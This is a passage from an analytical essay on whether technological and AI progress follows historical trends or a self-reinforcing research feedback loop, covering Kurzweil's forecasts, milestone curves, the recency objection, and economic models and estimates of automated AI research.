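The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further one extrapolates. When the drift is estimated from five years of changes, the typical forecast error is about five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the formula implies, but the average squared error was roughly twice as large as predicted. The model matched the data once they let shocks carry over from one year to the next, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. Beyond 11 years there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to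 check.

Forecasts for solar power show how wide the resulting ranges are. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes for solar panels, with an average fall of about 10 percent a year, yet they still gave about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Nagy and colleagues, using data up to 2009, forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A range that spans a factor of almost 30 may still help an energy planner, but it does not predict with "fair precision" when a technology will cross a threshold.

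The 53 technologies were also a selected group. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including crude oil, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Nuclear power became more expensive, and for decades experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three. The tests therefore show that a technology that has been improving steadily will probably keep improving for a decade or two, but not that technologies in general improve.

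Farmer and Lafond found several clear examples of abrupt changes of trend in these records and left them in the data, so the measured errors already include their effect. They judged such breaks neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless, which supports the trend reading as a default. But this evidence covers only breaks with ordinary causes, such as a shortage of materials or a new manufacturing process, and none of these technologies could take over the research that improved it.

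### A century of computing

Over longer periods, computing has improved faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The team included only devices that outperformed every earlier one, which avoids having to decide which machines were typical. They could reject a constant growth rate in all six series, and doubling times had become shorter.

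That agrees with Kurzweil but doesn't settle the shape of the curve. Nagy and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single jump in the growth rate. They compared the curves with a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves confidently. All three curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge enormously afterwards. The hyperbola also gave a singular date for each series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

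The best long records of computing are consistent with either smooth acceleration or a single sudden jump. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of processing speed, concluded that a major break occurred around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues were reluctant to read the breaks in their own curves as technological revolutions. They also pointed out that anyone who allows one break has no way to know that there won't be another. A curve with a break is therefore a poor forecasting tool, though it may still describe the past accurately.

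These results also limit the use of Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the law is a reasonable approximation only over short periods. A forecaster who extended the exponential trend from 1900 to 1940 would have badly underestimated the computers of 2000.

Kurzweil may also have picked machines that suited his curve. Replying to a critic on this point in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he asked whether anyone really imagined that a calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. Adding more devices, he wrote, only makes the separate S-curves easier to see. This is a good defense of the overall rise, which is far too large for selection to explain, but a weaker defense of the double exponential, since the choice of machines could easily change how much the curve bends.

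### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known predictions are that in 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both, and describes the second as what he calls the singularity. Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

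The forecasts began with hardware. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

These dates depend little on the estimate of the brain's power. If the brain were a thousand times as powerful as Kurzweil assumed, his formula would delay the first date by only eight or nine years. But the forecast requires the growth rate to keep rising on schedule for decades, and the price studies did not test forecasts more than about 20 years ahead.

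Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person. He expected much of the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and researchers already had models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

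The software step rests on a different kind of evidence from the hardware step. Scan resolution is a measured trend, but nobody had a curve that related resolution to understanding. A forecaster can extrapolate the price of a calculation fairly safely and still not know how many calculations, or which ones, a task requires.

His shorter-range forecasts mostly divide along the same line. He was close on supercomputers, which passed his estimate for the brain on the standard benchmark in 2013, about three years late. But he also expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain by 2025, and neuroscientists are nowhere near that. At a conference in 2003, he forecast that within five to ten years, drugs that block a gene controlling fat storage would let people eat freely without gaining weight. No such drug arrived in that time. He also expected devices in the 2020s that could make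 almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but there was no sign of them by late 2026.

The forecast about software is harder to score. By the mid-2020s, AI systems could converse, write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, which very few people expected in 2005. But engineers built them by training large neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans. A strict judge would mark the forecast down for getting the method wrong, while a lenient one would accept it because the law of accelerating returns never depended on one method. This choice affects any overall score for Kurzweil's record, because many of his predictions combine a capability, a date and a method.

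### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest claim, made in both the essay and the book, is that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. No price series measures progress in general, so he turned to the history of life and technology.

The 2005 book charts important events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. At one end, life began about 4 billion years ago and complex cells followed 2 billion years later. At the other, the personal computer was about 30 years old when the book came out, and the World Wide Web had followed it after 14 years. In both cases, the time to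 the next event is about half the event's age.

If that ratio holds all along the line, the gap between events shrinks to zero as their age does, and age is zero on the day someone draws the chart. Taken literally, the line in a book from 2005 puts the singularity in 2005. The line also describes hyperbolic growth, which reaches a true mathematical infinity, although Kurzweil maintained that growth rates would stay finite. It also conflicts with a pace that doubles every decade. Carried back just 1,000 years, that doubling would make progress in the eleventh century about 10³⁰ times slower than today, so he had to add that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

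Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had chosen events to fit the line, so he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a thicker band along the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped similar events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", from the formation of the Milky Way to the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor. These milestones also showed steady acceleration.

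Several researchers have since fitted explicit curves to milestones. Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev, two Russian scholars of long-run evolution, are the best known. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give these fits for the number of milestones per year at date t:

- Canonical milestones: 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- A second list, of "biological phase transitions": 1.886 / (2027 − t)

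Bellina and colleagues also propose a mechanism in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of existing things. If some fraction of these combinations succeeds, the rate of milestones follows the power law with p = 2, which gives a hyperbola of exactly this form. The model does not require superhuman minds, so in this respect it is a version of the trend reading.

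However, they warn against taking the dates literally. Milestones come one at a time, and when they wrote the model in discrete steps of fixed length, the singularity disappeared, as it does in Ord's example of yearly rounds. The continuous and discrete versions also diverge as the singular date approaches, so the fitted numbers are least reliable near that date, where a forecaster would most like to use them.

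### The recency objection

A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian might list the telephone, radio and television separately but treat the whole of early farming as one event. If the historian chooses roughly as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on for each tenfold step in age, the list will show hyperbolic acceleration towards the historian's own time, whatever the true pace of change.

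In the example below, one author makes a list in 1926 and another in 2026. Both choose events that are each half as old as the one before.

| Age of the event when the author writes | Years until the next event on the list | Date on the 1926 list | Date on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 326 | 426 |
| 800 | 400 | 1126 | 1226 |
| 400 | 200 | 1526 | 1626 |
| 200 | 100 | 1726 | 1826 |
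| 100 | 50 | 1826 | 1926 |
| 50 | 25 | 1876 | 1976 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 1901 | 2001 |

Both authors get a perfectly straight line on a chart like Kurzweil's, but the first would conclude that history reaches a singularity in 1926, and the second in 2026. The later list has no milestones between 1826 and 1926, although the earlier author found two there. As those events grew older, they stopped seeming important enough to include.

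The real lists look much like this. Modis's 28 milestones cover about eight tenfold steps of age, or roughly three and a half per step. The curve for the canonical milestones implies almost exactly the same number at every step, because in its formula the time left before 2029 shrinks to about 51 percent of its previous length with each milestone. The objection assumes equal numbers per tenfold step, so the hyperbola's close fit cannot be evidence against it.

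The fitted singular dates are 2027 and 2029, whereas most of the lists date from around 2000 or earlier. Defenders can argue that if recency explained everything, the curve should have pointed to the year of writing. But the singular date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving it by 27 years changes the interval between it and an event 10,000 years ago by about 0.3 percent, which no fit could detect. People often need a generation to recognize that an event was a milestone, and that delay would leave gaps at the recent end of a list and push the singular date a few decades past the time of writing.

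Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists give the same line. Combining many lists averages out each author's peculiarities, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share, and all of them were looking back from about the same point in history. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own.

A better defense relies on how long changes take, which doesn't depend on how many of them people remember. Major changes in animal body plans took tens of millions of years, whereas a quarter of the population in rich countries was using the World Wide Web within about a decade. No plausible bias in memory could hide changes that fast in the distant past, which supports the observation that change has sped up. But a few such comparisons aren't enough to distinguish a hyperbola from other accelerating curves, let alone to predict the date of a singularity.

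Records made at the time avoid the problem of memory, and they show less dramatic growth. Bellina and colleagues plotted the number of US patents and found rapid growth until about 1860, followed by ordinary exponential growth. The number of distinct technology codes, which classify what the patents are about, grew roughly linearly up to 1980. Patents are a crude measure, because legal rules affect how many people file and a trivial patent counts as much as a vital one. Still, if the pace of invention had been heading toward infinity in the 2020s, these figures should show some sign of it.

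Predictions test the trend better than reanalyzing the same lists does. If the acceleration is real, the singular date should stay fixed over time, whereas under the recency objection it will move later with each new generation of lists. The existing fits are already close to their singular dates. By October 2026, the formula for the canonical milestones implies a new milestone about every 13 months. The formula for the biological phase transitions implies one every six or seven weeks, and between four and six since the start of 2020. These would have to be events on the scale of the origin of farming or the industrial revolution, and even if modern AI counts as one, the others are hard to name.

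Modis himself has favored an S-curve for the milestones, in which the gaps between them shrink until the middle of the curve and then grow again. An S-curve and a runaway curve can look almost the same before the midpoint, so lists that end around 2000 cannot be used to tell them apart. The curves differ sharply after that point. A long wait for the next milestone would be consistent with an S-curve but would rule out the hyperbolas with dates of 2027 and 2029.

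## The argument for a feedback loop in AI research

The case for a feedback loop rests on a causal argument rather than a historical trend. Most critics accept that progress would speed up somewhat if machines did AI research, but they question whether each improvement would help enough with the next to keep progress accelerating.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The core of Good's 1965 argument fits into two sentences, which Ord quotes. Written out in steps, it is:

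1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 is fairly strong. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer, should be able to improve on its own design. This assumes that people succeeded through skill. If they were lucky, a better designer might have little to add. Step 4 is weaker because it requires the improvements to stay large. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent more capable than the first, the third is 5 percent more capable than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then designs a better one,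 but none is ever more than 22 percent more capable than the first.

Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one smarter than the smartest human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", such as wars, disasters or decisions not to build such machines. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

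The move from AI to AI+ requires only that people build AI by a method they can extend, such as a program they can improve or run on faster hardware. The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent better than its designers can always design one 10 percent better than itself, the fiftieth generation is over 100 times as capable as the original designers. Without this premise, the series might level off soon after passing the human range.

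Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability is small in absolute terms, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. This suggests that returns to intelligence are high near the top of the human range, but it doesn't show that they stay high over the next fifty generations. Turing's achievements also depended on his education, his colleagues and the state of mathematics at the time.

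### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky turned the premise into an economic question in his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mind that works on improving itself invests thinking and gets better thinking back, which it can invest again. He called the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. This return could be high at first and fall later, so the question is how it changes as the mind improves, rather than whether self-improvement is possible.

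Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in design, but humans can do far more. Natural selection also kept favoring larger brains for millions of years even though they use a lot of energy, which it would not have done if the benefits had fallen off sharply. He thought the history of science was less informative, because scientists' brains stayed the same throughout and nobody could use discoveries to improve them.

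Christiano pointed out in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, which weakens the evolutionary evidence. Once evolution began to favor traits useful for technology and culture, large gains may have been easy. AI developers, by contrast, already select their systems for useful abilities at every stage, so they are less likely to miss such gains. Humans also owe much of their advantage to knowledge that accumulates over generations, which one larger brain would not provide.

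### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the assumption of sustained growth. His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort. An AI system that is 10 percent better at research might then produce a successor only 5 percent better, as in the series that levels off.

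He adds that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that large increases in hardware have often brought modest gains in performance. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while results in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting have improved roughly linearly. He also places the burden of proof on those who claim that intelligence will grow by orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. Because that claim is extraordinary, he argues, they need strong evidence, and examples such as Turing are not enough.

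Supporters have a good reply to the main objection, which is that research becomes more difficult as it advances. Rising difficulty slows progress only if research capacity fails to keep up, and the feedback loop increases that capacity. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the loop but do not settle whether it is strong enough. The reply to the hardware argument is less decisive. Linear progress in chess is exponential on a different scale, but that ambiguity also makes it hard for supporters to show that gains in intelligence are proportionate.

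Models that count AI labor instead of measuring intelligence avoid this problem, and they represent Thorstad's objection with a number that researchers can try to estimate.

### A model of automated research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* divides the mechanism into two parts. AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce then builds AI systems that expand it further. Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research by humans:

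dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor, and δ sets the productivity of each researcher. Software is more efficient if it needs less computing power, or compute, to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

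The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers make relative progress half as fast.

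If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow exponentially too.

AI could restore that feedback in a much faster form. Suppose AI does all the research, and C is the compute available to run it. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research work, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

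dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held constant, this is the growth equation with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. It produces a singularity when p > 1, which happens exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which makes it easier to estimate than λ or β alone. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay constant while the number of researchers grows steadily, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so each doubling of L requires λ/β doublings of A. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* uses r to test for acceleration. If outputs double exactly once when cumulative inputs double, growth is exponential, and it accelerates only if they double more than once.

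| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to the singularity if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.15 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 29 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 15 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 | 5 months |

Two of the rows have the same r but different dates. A forecaster can therefore use an estimate of r to judge whether progress accelerates with fixed compute, but not how quickly. Even when r is below 1, progress could be very fast in the first months after automation, because the number of researchers would jump.

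The model leaves out gains in the quality of AI researchers. Ord therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would. But the model also makes two assumptions that favour faster growth. It assumes that cheaper training makes AI researchers cheaper to run by the same factor, and that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the second assumption is implausible. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. A value of λ that fits laboratories whose staff doubles or triples in a year may not fit a workforce that grows a thousandfold. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though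 perhaps later.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made some of the earlier estimates in *Estimating idea production*, a 2024 survey of methods with case studies that included software. Their estimate for the chess program Stockfish was below 1, while estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1. All had considerable uncertainty, partly because λ and β are hard to separate when research effort and efficiency have both grown smoothly.

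In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because software efficiency in several areas of machine learning and computer science seemed to be growing faster than the number of human researchers. If r is above 1, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on the same computers. But the estimate's margin above 1 was small compared with its uncertainty. In a companion report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

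The range for r is so wide because the published growth rates vary. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both rates. Annual growth in the efficiency of AI software ranges from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The table gives the r that each combination implies.

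| Annual growth in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues took threefold growth for both and so used an r of 1, exactly on the threshold. This is a reasonable central guess, but the data are consistent with a loop that fizzles out and with one that accelerates strongly. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of research effort, since many employees do no research and researchers use far more compute than they used to. Counting only people attributes to them progress that came partly from larger experiments, which makes the estimate of r too high.

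The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer a more skeptical estimate. According to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, they found in 2026 that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but the loop dies out only if β is greater than λ. The growing amount of resources needed for progress is also ambiguous evidence, because on an index that gains a fixed number of points each time efficiency doubles, each successive point would take more resources even if r were somewhat above 1. Garicano and Imas's finding is most useful as evidence against the assumption, implicit in Good's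 argument, that improvements stay as easy to find as researchers get better.

### Compute for experiments

In the model, a million AI researchers supply a million times as much labor as one. But they would have to share a fixed stock of computers to test their ideas. Experiments already used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the final training of models used the other 10 percent.

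How much this limit matters depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of each and then gets a thousand times as much labor. If research effort is the simple average of the two inputs, it rises about 500-fold. If it is their geometric mean, it rises about 32-fold. If it is their harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the scarcer input, it stays below double its starting level no matter how much labor is added.

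Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labor substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that they substitute well, but a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier suggested that they do not. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

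Eth and Davidson's main answer to the bottleneck is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In the intermediate case, research effort is a weighted geometric mean of labor and experimentation. If labor has a weight of one-third, close to one estimate of the share of salaries in the cost of developing a model, and the amount of useful experimentation is fixed, research effort rises with only the cube root of software efficiency, and r has to be above 3 for the loop to accelerate. If efficiency gains instead increase useful experimentation by the same factor as the workforce, the threshold returns to 1.

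How much efficiency gains help depends on the kind of experiment. A way to train small models with less compute lets researchers run more small experiments. But the value of many important discoveries may be apparent only in large models, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms beyond a certain quality bring no benefit until training compute increases enough to make use of them. With fixed compute, AI researchers could then keep improving algorithms indefinitely without making AI more capable.

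They also give a reason to doubt that this would happen. Researchers have spent the past decade with rapidly growing compute, which gave them an incentive to look for methods that work well at large scale. With fixed compute, they would look for different methods, and past data can't show how many such methods exist. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that experiments are needed to inform the debate. Cunningham and colleagues list one option, which is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and measure how much progress each makes, though this would be expensive.

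### Training time and unautomated work

Training a new model can take months, which limits how often the loop can repeat. Eth and Davidson reply that the same efficiency gains can shorten training. If better algorithms halve the computation a model needs, the developer can train it in half the time on the same chips. But a developer who uses a gain to shorten training gives up the larger or better model that the full training run would have produced. The minimum generation time that Ord expects would also limit how much training can be shortened.

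Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI does 90 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 10 percent at their usual speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. A thousandfold speed-up would require AI to take over almost all of the remaining work. The bottleneck might be choosing which problems to study, a skill researchers often call taste.

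The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training needs two processes and AI can improve only one. As that process becomes cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all the cost of training, and progress stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

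*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that the spurts are likely to come from changes to a model's instructions or the software around it, because AI agents can cheaply test thousands of them. Initial training on large amounts of data is harder to improve because learning whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. Data may be a separate constraint. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data, and filtering existing data may work only once, though AI could help produce new data for later stages of training.

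People who expect a feedback loop think these obstacles are temporary. Noahpinion reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple addition to solving major open problems in about three years. He thinks that in AI research, like mathematics, a computer can check many results and persistent researchers can make much progress. This argument is good for the parts of research with quick tests, but weaker for full-scale training, where checking one result may take months and use a large share of a company's compute.

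### Feedback through chips and investment

Holding compute fixed is a simplification, because two other feedback loops would increase it. Forethought divides the loops into software, chip technology and chip production. In the equation L = CA, the software loop raises A and the two chip loops raise C. The chip loops are slower, but they could keep a software loop going after it would otherwise have stopped.

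Feedback loops in software and chip design can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose AI researchers work in both fields, each with its own ratio r, and progress in either enlarges the workforce for both. Growth then accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1, as they would if each were 0.6. An r below 1 for software therefore does not rule out an explosion, though the explosion would have to wait for new generations of chips.

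Diminishing returns to ideas do not hold back chip production the way they hold back research, because building a second identical factory requires no new ideas. The obstacles are the money, materials, energy and time that factories need, and the physical work that AI would have to automate.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of such links, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the combined strength of these feedbacks overcomes diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation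 advanced quickly enough.

The date is the least reliable part of this result. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple, and the singularity it produces could not occur if research, training and factory construction each take some minimum time. The low figure of 5 percent is more interesting because it suggests that, in the calibrated model, automated software research nearly sustains acceleration on its own, so a modest contribution from the rest of the economy is enough. If r for software were 0.4, the rest of the economy would have to contribute much more.

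Part of the economic feedback already exists within individual companies, where better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. But AI companies get most of their funds from outside investors, so for now this loop depends more on what investors expect than on what customers pay. The loop is hard to see in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

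### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for everything from slight assistance to full automation. Their test is whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stayed the same. This could happen with only partial automation if AI's help grows quickly enough, and it could fail to happen even with full automation if diminishing returns are severe.

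They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The calculation works as follows:

1. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. With r at 1, research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency, or progress will slow down.
3. So those 4.5 points have to make AI research twice as productive, which works out at about 15 percent per point.

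They then estimated the actual gain. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best publicly available models gained 16 points. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration.

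Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam used his own model and similarly estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong.

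Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so the fourfold estimate would be enough. But effort has probably grown faster than staff numbers suggest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such rapid growth would lower r and raise the threshold, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of total research spending goes to AI coding.

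The 9 percent is an average over a period in which the gain was increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If AI did all the research and compute for experiments were not a constraint, each doubling of efficiency would double research effort by allowing twice as many AI researchers to run. That would give 15 percent per point, before counting any improvement in the quality of those researchers. Whether the loop reaches the threshold therefore depends largely on how far automation goes before experiments or unautomated tasks limit it.

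In a note published by METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, two members of the team called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain step was how more capable AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress, which is essentially Chalmers's proportionality thesis in a form that companies could measure.

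A loop could also become self-sustaining without speeding up AI progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as programming and parts of mathematics, and use those skills to keep improving themselves. Their judgment in fields where work is harder to check might still advance at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

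## What each reading predicts, and which observations separate them

Estimates of the loop's current strength fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on the inputs. Another way to compare the trend and loop readings is to look for observations that would fit the predictions of only one of them.

| Question | Trend reading | Loop reading |
|---|---|---|
| What shape does the curve of progress have? | The shape that fits past data, usually exponential, continues. | Growth leaves the earlier curve once AI does enough of the research, and levels off near some limit. |
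| What sets the speed of progress? | The date, or inputs that rise steadily over time. | The level that AI has reached. |
| Does progress outrun growth in human researchers and compute? | No. Progress slows if both stop growing. | Yes. Progress keeps its pace or speeds up even if both stop growing. |
| What happens to generation time? | It stays about the same or falls at its usual rate. | It falls as machines take over from people, until it reaches a floor. |
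| Who gets the gains? | They spread, and the leader stays ahead by a steady margin. | In the strongest version, one developer pulls away from the rest. In others, the gains spread. |
| What form does the forecast take? | A date. | A condition, such as full automation of AI research. |

The shape of the curve is the easiest of these to plot, but it is weak evidence by itself because a curve can bend for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as more investment or a new method. In a written exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program built by human researchers that broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI.

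The relation between progress and its inputs is a better test because it concerns the cause. If people supply the ideas, a company that stopped hiring and buying chips should see its progress slow, since ideas get harder to find, but progress should continue at the same pace or speed up if AI supplies enough of the research. Leading companies are unlikely to run this experiment, so economists estimate how much of past progress the inputs explain and treat the rest as a possible sign of feedback. But the rest also includes the effect of anything they failed to measure, such as better training data.

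AI has become more capable every year, so past records can't easily show whether the speed of progress depends on the date or on the level of AI. A long interruption would help separate the two. In the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to computing, the doubling time depends on the year, so progress after a ten-year stall would be faster than before it. If speed depends on the level of AI, progress would resume at the speed it had when it stopped. Comparing companies could also help. If speed depends on the level of AI, then of two companies with equal staff and chips, the one with better AI for internal use should improve faster.

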